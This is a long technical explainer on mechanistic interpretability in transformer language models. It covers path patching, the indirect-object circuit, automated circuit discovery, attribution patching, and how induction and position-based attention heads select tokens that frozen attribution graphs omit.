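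The choice of token is not decisive in this two-hop recall example because the prompt mentions only one city. Suppose the text mentioned Oakland first and then asked about Dallas. The model might represent California at one token and Texas at the other, and copying from the wrong one would lead to "Sacramento". A frozen graph could still show that the answer went through Texas, but it would not explain why the heads attended to Dallas. Whether the choice of token is decisive therefore depends on the prompt and the outputs being compared.

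### The role of "National"

The acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", is a mixed case. The model completes it with "DAG", whereas "DAM" would be correct if the last word were "Museum". This difference comes from the last word itself, and the graph explains it through the features for "Group".

The alternative could also be a completion that starts with a second N. The prompt already contains the first letter of the acronym, so the model has to move on to "Digital". If the heads attended to "National" instead, copying the word's initial in the same way would plausibly produce another N. The choice of which token to attend to may well determine which of these two outputs the model gives.

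This helps explain why Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" has more influence than the graph shows. Its features might, for instance, help the heads find "Digital" by marking "National" as already used or by marking where the name begins. These are guesses, and "National" may instead hardly matter once the N is in the text. A frozen graph would give the word very small edges in all of these cases.

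In the graph, the features for an acronym that has begun with N have positive edges to the logit for "DAG", but those edges don't show whether the features also direct attention to the second word.

The original interventions on this prompt also held attention fixed, so they can't distinguish between the possibilities. A better test would suppress the features on "National" twice, once with the attention patterns fixed and once with them free to change. If the output changed only when the patterns were free, that would confirm the suspicion that the word acts through attention, though it would not identify the heads responsible or whether "National" affected their queries or their keys.

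## Separating query, key and value effects by path patching

Path patching can identify the heads through which a word like "National" acts, and separate its effects on their queries from its effects on their keys. It is a form of activation patching that changes the signal from one component to another while holding the other signals fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the method to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names.

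### The procedure

The test sentences look like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right completion is "Mary", the indirect object. The contrast prompt has the same grammar but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing marks any name as the answer. The metric is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

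Suppose you want to know whether one head (the sender) affects the queries of a later head (the receiver). The steps are:

1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run the clean prompt again, giving the sender its contrast output and holding every other head at its clean output. Record the query that the receiver computes from this altered residual stream.
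4. Run the clean prompt a last time, giving the receiver the recorded query and leaving its keys and values alone. Let everything after the receiver recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with its original value.

If the sender wrote $o$ on the clean prompt and $o'$ on the contrast prompt, the receiver's query changes from $q$ to

$$q + W_Q\,(o' - o),$$

setting aside normalization and the MLP layers in between. The procedure lets those MLP layers recompute, so the path includes routes through them but not through other heads. To measure a key or value effect, you record and replace the receiver's key or value instead. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, you make the final residual stream the receiver. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

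Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the model so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, becomes

$$y = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big).$$

In a normal run, all four copies are the same. Giving only $x_3$ the contrast input changes only the path through both layers.

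They also reverse the test. A researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter and feeds the contrast input to all the others. If the list is good, the output should hardly change. The score is the proportion explained:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the unlisted paths get the contrast input}}{\text{average change when every path gets it}} .$$

### What each kind of patch replaces

Write a head's output as $h(q, k, v)$, with primes for values from the contrast prompt.

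| What the researcher replaces | The head computes | What a change in the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | $h(q', k', v')$ | The head matters somehow |
| Attention pattern | $h(q', k', v)$ | Where the head attends matters |
| Query | $h(q', k, v)$ | What the head is looking for matters |
| Key | $h(q, k', v)$ | What it can match on the earlier tokens matters |
| Value | $h(q, k, v')$ | What it copies matters |

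Patching a whole attention head combines the effect of which tokens it attends to with the effect of what it copies from them. It also changes the input to every later component that reads from the head, so you can't tell from a large effect which of those components mattered.

Attention-pattern patching gives a head the attention weights from the contrast prompt but keeps the clean values. This measures the part of the head's behaviour that a frozen graph leaves out. It requires prompts whose tokens line up, because a weight on the fourth token is meaningless if that token plays a different role in each prompt. It also doesn't separate the effects of queries and keys or show which earlier component shaped them. Path patching is narrower than any method in the table because it replaces only the part of a query, key or value that came from one earlier component.

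### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of the clean prompts, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had the strongest positive direct effect. At the last token of the prompt they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. To check the copying separately, the researchers passed names through the heads' OV circuits as though each head had attended to nothing else. The same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. (Two further heads do the reverse and lower the logit of the name they attend to.)

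A name mover would copy "John" just as readily, so the model's answer depends on why the name mover attends to "Mary". By patching paths into the name movers' queries, the researchers identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they named S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, "John". At the last token, these heads attend mostly to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers did not patch the name movers' keys or values. They assumed, plausibly but without testing it, that the values just carry the name and that the key of a name so early in the sentence probably contains little task-specific information.

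Replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences in which Mary does the giving changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" by almost as much as it had preferred "Mary". The name movers' attention had shifted to the first "John". Because this experiment replaced whole head outputs, it isn't confined to the query path, but the shift in attention fits the query explanation well.

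The S-inhibition heads depend mainly on their values. Two kinds of head supply these at the second "John":

- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first.
- Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, here "went". On ordinary text, such heads help a model to repeat a phrase.

Both supply a signal that mostly encodes the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Previous-token heads mark "went" as the word after "John", and the induction heads can find "went" because this mark affects their keys.

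Patching the inputs separately also showed that the duplicate-token heads help the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values but hurt it through the same heads' keys. Patching each whole head would have combined these opposing effects.

The full circuit has 26 heads, and it kept 87% of the logit difference when the researchers set everything outside it to average values from the contrast prompts. If this account is right, repeating the correct answer as well should confuse the model. When the researchers inserted a sentence about Mary's day before the one in which John gives her something, the model preferred "John" on 23% of the prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

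### What a frozen graph of this prompt would lose

The circuit has four main links, and a frozen graph can represent only the ones that act on values or logits.

| Sender | Receiver | Input affected | In a frozen graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Key | Omitted |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | S-inhibition heads | Mainly value | Kept |
| S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Query | Omitted |
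| Name movers | Logits | None (direct effect) | Kept |

The graph would have a strong edge from the "Mary" token to the "Mary" logit, because the name movers copy the name. It could also trace information from the second "John" to the last token, since the S-inhibition heads carry it there in their values. But that information affects the output mostly through the name movers' queries, where the graph has no edges, so the route would have almost no connection to the output. Pruning ranks nodes by their linear effect on the output, so it could well delete the route.

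The remaining explanation is that the model output "Mary" because it copied "Mary". It would omit the rule the model followed, roughly "give the name that has not been repeated".

Better features would not bring the missing links back. They run from one head to another, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first. (It failed when they removed all the later ones together.)

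### What later work has revised

Most of the circuit has held up. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) retraced it without patching, by dividing each head's scores and outputs among the earlier components that contributed to them. Wang and colleagues had named three links between heads, and the input (query, key or value) through which each link acts. For each link, the expected senders appeared among the top 100 contributors to that input in at least 95% of the traces over 100 prompts. This is a fairly loose criterion, but the senders typically ranked between 1 and 3.

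The two accounts disagree about the induction heads' queries. Chen and colleagues rank the duplicate-token heads as the largest contributor to them, whereas Wang and colleagues had patched paths into those queries and found no significant effect. Both results could be right, because a signal can supply much of an attention score without affecting the answer, for instance if the head would have attended to the same token anyway. The patching result is better evidence of whether the answer depends on a link, because Chen and colleagues measure what contributed on a given prompt, not what would happen if that contribution changed.

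A larger revision is that the task may not have a single circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) used a method called ACC++ to trace the signals that cause each head's attention on individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits fell into distinct groups that depended heavily on which name came first, and heads received different signals in different groups. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, smaller changes of wording mattered more. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with both name orders, so their circuit may combine mechanisms that never operate together on one prompt.

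### Why the shares do not add up

Query, key and value effects cannot be treated as percentages of a head's contribution. The two-token example, in which a head adds 3.52 to the logit for "Sally", shows why.

Suppose the whole score of 3 comes from a single product of a feature on the last token and a feature on "Sally". Removing either feature makes the product zero and reduces the head's contribution by 2.45, the same drop as when a key feature supplied the whole score.

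| What is missing | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|
| Query feature | 2.45 |
| Key feature | 2.45 |
| Query and key features | 2.45 |
| Value | 3.52 |
| All three | 3.52 |

The separate query, key and value effects sum to 8.42, more than twice what the head contributed. Each measurement is correct, but the query and key effects are the same loss measured twice, and the value effect overlaps with both.

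Removing the parts one after another gives effects that sum to 3.52, but each part's share depends on the order. If the query feature is removed first, it accounts for 2.45, the key feature for nothing and the value for the remaining 1.08. If the value is removed first, it accounts for the full 3.52.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Putting contrast activations into a clean run tests whether a part is necessary, while putting clean activations into a contrast run tests whether it is sufficient. In this example, the query and key features each look necessary, but restoring either one alone in the contrast run does nothing because their product is still zero.

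Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured overlap of this kind in a two-layer model built only from attention layers. They proposed a simple account of what each input to its two induction heads depends on, and tested the accounts separately and then together:

| Simplified input | Proportion explained | Proportion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| Query | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Key | 53.3% | 46.7% |
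| All three | 28.2% | 71.8% |

The separate losses add up to 133.9%, so they can't be shares of the whole effect. Simplifying all three inputs together lost only 71.8%. Some of the gap may come from the metric, which averages absolute changes in the model's loss, so a rise and a fall on the same token can cancel in the joint test.

### Searching for edges automatically

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in which one head is in a later layer than the other. Splitting each pair by query, key and value gives 28,512 possible links. Wang and colleagues searched by hand, using each result to decide what to test next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search.

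ACDC starts with every edge in place and works from the output back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the signal from the contrast prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. The nodes can be whole heads or separate query, key and value inputs. With separate inputs, the remaining edges also show through which input one head affects another.

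On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Because ACDC removes edges one at a time, if two edges do the same job, it can drop whichever it tests first and make the other look essential. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of testing changed the outcome.

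Edge attribution patching replaces these experiments with a gradient. If a sender's output would change from $o$ to $o'$, and $x_r$ is the residual stream as the receiver's query, key or value input reads it, the estimated change in the metric $L$ is

$$(o' - o)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_r}.$$

One backward pass supplies the gradients for every receiver, and two forward passes supply the outputs. *Attribution Patching* describes using this method for the paths from every head to the query, key and value inputs of every later head. Nanda estimates that gradients cut the compute needed to patch every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the larger GPT-2 XL by a factor of about 30,000. The gradient runs through the softmax, so unlike a frozen graph it captures changes in attention, though it does this poorly when attention is saturated.

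AtP*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, deals with saturation by computing the softmax exactly and using a gradient only for what comes afterwards. For a query, it combines the contrast query with the clean keys to get new attention weights $A'_j$, and then estimates the effect as

$$\sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_j}.$$

In the two-token example, the logit is linear in the attention weights, so the corrected estimates equal the true drops. They are 2.45 and 2.92, where the plain gradient gave 1.26 and 0.03. Correcting every query and key in a model takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The correction does not make the effects additive, and the query and key features would each still get 2.45.

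AtP* also addresses a problem that arises when a component helps the answer directly but hurts it through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either estimate can make an important component look useless. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. In a test on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from the softmax correction. The researchers measured how well AtP* ranks components, so their results don't establish that its estimates of effect size are accurate.

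### The choice of contrast prompt

Patching can only show the effects of what differs between the two prompts. Suppose the contrast prompt changes only the second "John" to "Mary". The tokens before that point are the same in both runs, so their keys and values are too, and patching them has no effect. The name movers would appear not to depend on the key or value of the first "Mary", even though they copy the answer from it. Nanda adds that patching with such a pair can't show how the model recognises that the sentence calls for a name.

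Path patching detects only the effects of what differs between two prompts, and this selectivity can be useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model usually continues with another number. When they patched two heads with signals from a prompt containing a different number, this had no effect on whether the continuation was a number. Adding random noise to one head's input lowered the chance of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, and doing the same to the other lowered it to 83.9%. The heads probably help to recognise that the text contains a number, which is true of both prompts, so whether they belong in the circuit depends on the question being asked.

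Conmy and colleagues found that all the automated methods they tested were also very sensitive to the choice of replacement signal. On two small transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with contrast prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced signals with zeros. Zeros don't work well everywhere, however, and gave Wang and colleagues noisy results in GPT-2 small.

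### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers identified eight of these as backup name movers, four of which closely resembled the originals. One of the heads that normally lowers the right answer's logit began to raise it. The researchers suspect that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, caused this redundancy, but they did not test this.

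A small effect after a knockout is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because later heads may compensate for the loss. Path patching avoids this problem when it measures a direct effect on the logits, because it holds the other heads at their clean outputs. When the receiver is a query in the middle of the model, however, the heads after it recompute their outputs and may still compensate.

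Backup heads also make the 87% figure harder to interpret, because a circuit can reproduce most of a behaviour and still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues looked for missing parts by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. For some sets of heads, the two then differed by as much as 3.09 in logit difference, nearly the size of the original effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority is enough to explain the result and the other voters seem unnecessary.

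*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) traces circuits from a single forward pass, partly because patching can miss alternative routes and cause self-repair. This method doesn't intervene on the model, so it can't trigger a backup head, but it also doesn't test what would happen if a signal were different.

### Cost

Exact path patching needs at least one new forward pass for each link and each pair of prompts, so testing all 28,512 links between heads in GPT-2 small on 200 pairs would take more than 5 million passes. Finer units require many more passes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a 1,024-token prompt when each token position is treated separately.

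They recommend using gradients to shortlist components and then patching those components. Patching shows which shortlisted components the gradients overrated, but it doesn't find important components left off the shortlist. To check for these, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect among them.

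## Induction: copying what followed last time

In induction, when a token A that was last followed by token B appears again, the model raises the probability of B. The predicted token is a copy of whichever earlier token an attention head attends to, so induction is perhaps the clearest case in which a frozen graph omits the step that determines the output, which is the selection of the token to attend to.

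### The two-head circuit

Elhage and colleagues discovered that two attention heads in different layers can do this together. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The circuit then works as follows:

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to "Aunt" and writes a mark into the residual stream that means "the previous token was Aunt".
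2. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer, the induction head, computes a query from the current token.
3. The query matches the mark in the key at "Sally", so the induction head attends to "Sally".
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" and raises its logit.

The mark is needed because the tokens "Sally" and "Aunt" don't match. A head that only compared tokens would attend to the first "Aunt" and copy "Aunt" again. A model with a single attention layer can't use this circuit, because a head in an earlier layer has to write the mark.

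The link between the two heads is K-composition, in which an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's keys. Write $W_{OV}^{prev}$ for the product $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head and $W_{QK}^{ind}$ for the QK matrix of the induction head. If the previous-token head gives nearly all its attention to position $j-1$, it adds $W_{OV}^{prev} x_{j-1}$ to the stream at position $j$. The induction head's score for position $j$ then includes the term

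$$x_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{ind}\, W_{OV}^{prev}\, x_{j-1},$$

which compares the current token with the token before $j$. In an induction head, this term is large when those two tokens are the same.

A frozen-attention graph can include an edge from "Aunt" to the mark on "Sally", but not the K-composition through which that mark makes the induction head attend to "Sally".

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, restates the circuit in terms of features. The previous-token head turns a feature X on one token into a feature prev(X) on the next. The induction head's QK circuit matches X on the query side with prev(X) on the key side, and its OV circuit turns a feature Y at the attended token into a feature for saying Y. The QK circuit may also compare the tokens one step further back, which would make the match more specific.

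Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words usually follow others don't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. They also examined the weights. If the product $W_{QK}^{ind} W_{OV}^{prev}$ matches tokens with themselves, most of its eigenvalues should be positive, as should most eigenvalues of an OV circuit that copies. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures.

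The original account said that the only significant composition in the two-layer model was K-composition with a single first-layer head, but a bug had distorted the measurement, and the heads interact more than first reported. The two-head circuit describes the main mechanism well, but real induction heads use other information too, as the path-patching results of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also suggest.

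Induction heads are hard to identify from their weights in larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) instead defines them by two properties on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers and argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. Removing the heads gave strong evidence for this in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Their induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as in-context learning sharply improved. If even a weaker version of the claim is right, frozen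 graphs omit a step that models use all the time.

### "Sally" because of "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the frozen graph, features for "Sally" at its first mention have direct edges to features for saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

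They call the result "a kind of regression" because researchers had already explained induction in small models using older methods. Those researchers looked at the QK circuits, so they could see that the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

The omission matters when predicting what the model would do on a slightly different prompt. If the first sentence were "I always loved visiting Sally", without "Aunt", the two-head circuit predicts that the model would be less likely to repeat the name. The frozen graph of the original prompt gives no reason to expect a difference, because the edges that matter start at "Sally".

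Letting gradients flow through the attention pattern might not reveal the role of "Aunt" either, because saturation can hide the preceding token that made the match possible, as Elhage and colleagues warned in their original paper.

### What QK attributions added

Kamath and colleagues returned to the same prompt with QK attributions and examined the two steps of the circuit separately.

For the copying step, they started at the second "Aunt" and followed the edges into the "Sally" logit and the features for saying "Sally". A small set of heads carried these edges from the first mention. The feature pairs behind those heads' scores amounted to two heuristics: attend to any name, and attend in particular to the names of aunts and uncles.

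For the marking step, they looked at the edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Most of these linked an "Aunt" feature to a feature meaning "the previous token was Aunt", and nearly all the strong ones ran through the same few heads. These heads' attention scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side and, on the key side, "title preceding a name" features, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". So these heads respond to what the two tokens are, and may not just be attending one position back.

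The explanation differs slightly from the textbook circuit because the key feature used in the copying step was "name of an aunt or uncle", which is broader than "the previous token was Aunt". If the text had also mentioned "Uncle Bob", this feature would presumably have been active on "Bob" too, and something else would have had to favour "Sally".

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports a similarly broad match in an induction head from the indirect-object circuit. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", this head attends from the second "John" to "went". A "names" component on the query side and a "token followed a name" component on the key side contributed most to its score. Editing these components removed the induction pattern entirely, so the head depends on them. But "and" also follows a name, so if the key component is active there too, this pair alone can't explain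 why the head attends to "went" rather than "and".

Kamath and colleagues tested their explanation of "Aunt Sally" by scaling down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys, which stopped Haiku from repeating the name. They steered only the heads that carried a large share of the edges between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of all the heads in the model.

The model then predicted generic names for aunts, so it evidently still represented that an aunt's name should come next but no longer took the name from the text. This is good evidence that the features act through the keys. Steering had to cover that many heads partly because other heads compensate when the steered ones stop attending.

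### "Aunt Mary Sue" and two independent matches

A longer name shows that an attention score can combine several matches. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate feature pairs behind the attention to "Sue":

- "Mary" on the query side with "token after Mary" on the key side;
- "name of an aunt or uncle" on both sides.

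The cross terms, such as "Mary" on the query side with "name of an aunt or uncle" on the key side, contributed little. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the matrix of contributions has a rank of at least 2. To see what this means, suppose each pair contributes 2 points and the cross terms contribute nothing:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the head were making a single comparison, each entry would be the product of one number for its query feature and one for its key feature. Since both diagonal entries are 2, the cross terms would have to multiply to 4. They are near zero, so the head must be making at least two comparisons at once. Kamath and colleagues call even this "a dramatic oversimplification" and saw several other kinds of pair contribute too.

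The two matches can do different jobs even if they add the same amount to the score. Suppose the aunt match also applies to the earlier "Mary", which is part of the aunt's name, and that ten other tokens have scores of 0. "Sue" then scores 4 and "Mary" scores 2, which gives these attention weights:

| | "Sue" | "Mary" | Ten other tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both matches present | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
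| Aunt match removed | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| "Mary" match removed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The aunt match raises the scores of both parts of the name equally, so it increases attention to them relative to the rest of the text but doesn't change the ratio between "Sue" and "Mary". The "Mary" match makes the head attend more to "Sue" than to "Mary". A breakdown of the score for "Sue" would list two contributions of 2 without showing this difference.

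### Several matches in one text

Kamath and colleagues set aside the effect of position, so their analysis doesn't explain recency. If a text contains several names with titles, each name should attend to the closest title. But the feature pair "first name" and "title preceding a name" fits every earlier title equally well. Something related to position must favor the closest one, and the feature pairs they found don't show what it is.

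The copying step has the same problem. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt Meg", both names match when "Aunt" comes up a third time. Fairly small differences between their scores determine whether the model repeats the more recent name, the more frequent one or a mixture.

The theoretical paper *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes how a two-layer induction circuit could handle such cases. If every match gets the same score, the head averages over the tokens that followed the matches. With two mentions of "Aunt Sally" and one of "Aunt Meg", "Sally" gets two thirds of the attention shared by the matches. When the scale of the attention weights is large, the head attends only to places where a whole run of preceding tokens matches. At a moderate scale, places with shorter matches, or none, also get some attention.

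The head can therefore act as anything from a strict lookup to a smoothed average, depending on how far apart the scores are. A frozen graph would show edges of different sizes from "Sally" and "Meg", but not how much of the preceding text each one had matched.

### Many heads behind one edge

Large models have many induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on random sequences repeated once, and counted heads whose induction score was above 0.3. Ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads on 128-token sequences. They copied less accurately as the distance between the repeats grew, even within the length of text they were trained on. Models with a separate component for copying had only 4 induction heads and copied better.

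*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some induction heads respond to long matching prefixes and others to short ones, so these heads are not all duplicates. In the "Aunt Sally" text, a short-prefix head could attend to "Sally" after matching just "Aunt", while a long-prefix head would need more of the preceding words to repeat.

A single induction rule may also be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* trains thousands of small replacement heads, each of which writes in only one direction, to imitate a model's attention layers. One of them performs induction only for the word "you". It attends from the current token (the query) to an earlier "you" (the key) when the token just before that "you" matches the current token. This replacement head corresponds almost equally to two of the original model's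 induction heads. About a quarter of the replacement heads were spread over more than one original head.

The edge from "Sally" to its logit sums the contributions of all such heads. Even if every head copies the same name, the heads may have attended to it for different reasons, and a single explanation of the edge would hide those differences.

### Fuzzy induction

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also match tokens that are merely similar. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for examining attention heads and uses it to show how this fuzzy induction works in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

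They looked for induction heads by measuring how much attention each head gives to literal matches in ordinary text. Heads in early layers often copied literally, while heads in the middle layers made looser matches, which this measure doesn't count. They found heads that match words across languages and heads that match words with their antonyms, the first item of one list with the first item of another, and "aunt" with "uncle".

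One middle-layer head that works on poetry does some ordinary induction, such as attending from "I'm" to whatever followed an earlier "I'm". But in one passage, its strongest attention ran from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before.

QK attributions showed that the two places shared a sound. The largest contribution to the score came from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. These features play the same roles as in literal induction, but the head matches a sound rather than a particular word.

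The copying itself was literal. The main value feature indicated that the current token was a line break, and the main output feature was for producing a line break. Luger and colleagues conclude that the fuzziness lies wholly in the QK circuit. They base this conclusion on attributions for one passage, without an intervention like the one on "Aunt Sally", so the conclusion is less well tested.

If they are right, a frozen graph would show an edge from the earlier line break to the logit for a new one, but that edge would look the same for a rhyme as for an exact repetition. You might conclude that the head copies line breaks and miss that it had matched a rhyme.

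Even QK attributions could leave part of a head's attention pattern unexplained. Luger and colleagues note that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. They studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so they would not see rules that depend on competition between keys.

### Copying tokens and copying words

The induction heads described so far copy one token at a time, but many words consist of several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of head that copies the whole word at once. They call the two types token-level and concept-level induction heads.

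To find concept-level heads, they built prompts from random tokens followed by a multi-token word, then repeated the random tokens. They took each head's output just before the word was due to reappear and inserted it into a run where the first half of the prompt was different. Some heads raised the probability of the word's second token, one step early. A head that copied only the next token would not be expected to do this, so these heads probably carry information about the whole word.

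The two types of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token-level heads attend to "window". The concept-level heads attend to "ane", because models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token. A few heads attend to both.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each type of head, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary text. The model had to continue a list of ten words with copies, translations, synonyms or antonyms:

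| Task | Token-level heads removed | Concept-level heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy falls |

These results are for Llama-2-7b. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token-level heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Removing either type of head alone did not prevent the copying of English words, because the other type can also copy them.

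With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a Python loop, wrote an equivalent list comprehension.

The concept-level heads seem to copy a word's meaning independently of its language. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt for translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted these heads' outputs into the model's run on a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". Transplanting the outputs of a separate set, called function vector heads, changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

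A frozen graph could capture some of this, because much of the difference between the two routes is in what the heads copy. An edge from "window" would suggest token-level copying, and an edge from "ane" that carries the meaning of the whole word would suggest concept-level copying. In a translation, the graph might also show separate contributions from the word's meaning and the target language. The graph would distinguish translation from exact copying, but it couldn't make a similar distinction for the rhyme.

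But the graph would not explain why the model translated one word in the list and not another. The same heads could copy any of the ten words, so the answer depends on which word they attend to. If the word is a single token, both types of head would attend to the same place and the graph would add their contributions together, so it might not even separate the two routes. This could apply to "Sally".

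The experiments on concept-level heads don't fill the gap either, because they don't separate keys from values. Feucht and colleagues measured where the heads attend and what happens when their whole outputs are moved or removed. A token-level head needs only a mark from the previous token to make the match. A concept-level head attends to the end of a word, several tokens after the text it has to match, so the mark would have to travel further. Changing only the keys at the end of the word, as Kamath and colleagues did for "Sally", would test whether such a mark exists.

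## Attention driven by position: previous tokens, counting and order

An attention head selects by content when its attention scores depend on what the tokens are or mean, and by position when the scores depend on where the tokens are, for example one token back or third in a list. An induction head selects a token by what came before it, but the previous-token head that supplies this information may attend one token back whatever that token is. To tell the two kinds of selection apart, you can change the tokens while keeping their positions, or insert filler text so that the same tokens are further apart.

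When a head selects tokens purely by position, freezing its attention loses very little. Changing features would not change where the head attends, so the term that freezing deletes is already zero. For a previous-token head, the graph shows that information came from the previous token and leaves out only that the head selected it for being one place back. Freezing loses much more when attention depends on position and content together, or when the model computes a position and stores it in features, as it does when counting characters.

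### How position enters an attention score

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. If $e_i$ is the embedding and $p_i$ the position vector, the score in the first layer (setting aside normalization) is

$$(e_i+p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j+p_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j .$$

The first term compares the two tokens, and the last compares only their positions. The middle terms combine token and position, as when a particular word attends to whatever is near the start of the text. Because the position vectors are in the residual stream, sparse dictionary learning can find features for them, and a breakdown of the score into feature pairs can include position.

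Many newer models, including Gemma and Llama, use rotary position encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. Each head instead splits its queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly from one token to the next and others very slowly.

A single pair of coordinates shows what this does to the score. Let $q$ and $k$ be the two-dimensional query and key before rotation, at positions $i$ and $j$, and let $R(\alpha)$ be a rotation by the angle $\alpha$. If the pair turns by $\theta$ per token, then

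$$\text{score}_{ij} = \big(R(i\theta)\,q\big)^\top \big(R(j\theta)\,k\big) = q^\top R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\,k = |q|\,|k| \cos(\varphi - d\theta),$$

where $d = i - j$ is the distance back to the key token and $\varphi$ is the angle from $q$ to $k$ before rotation. The positions $i$ and $j$ affect the score only through their difference.

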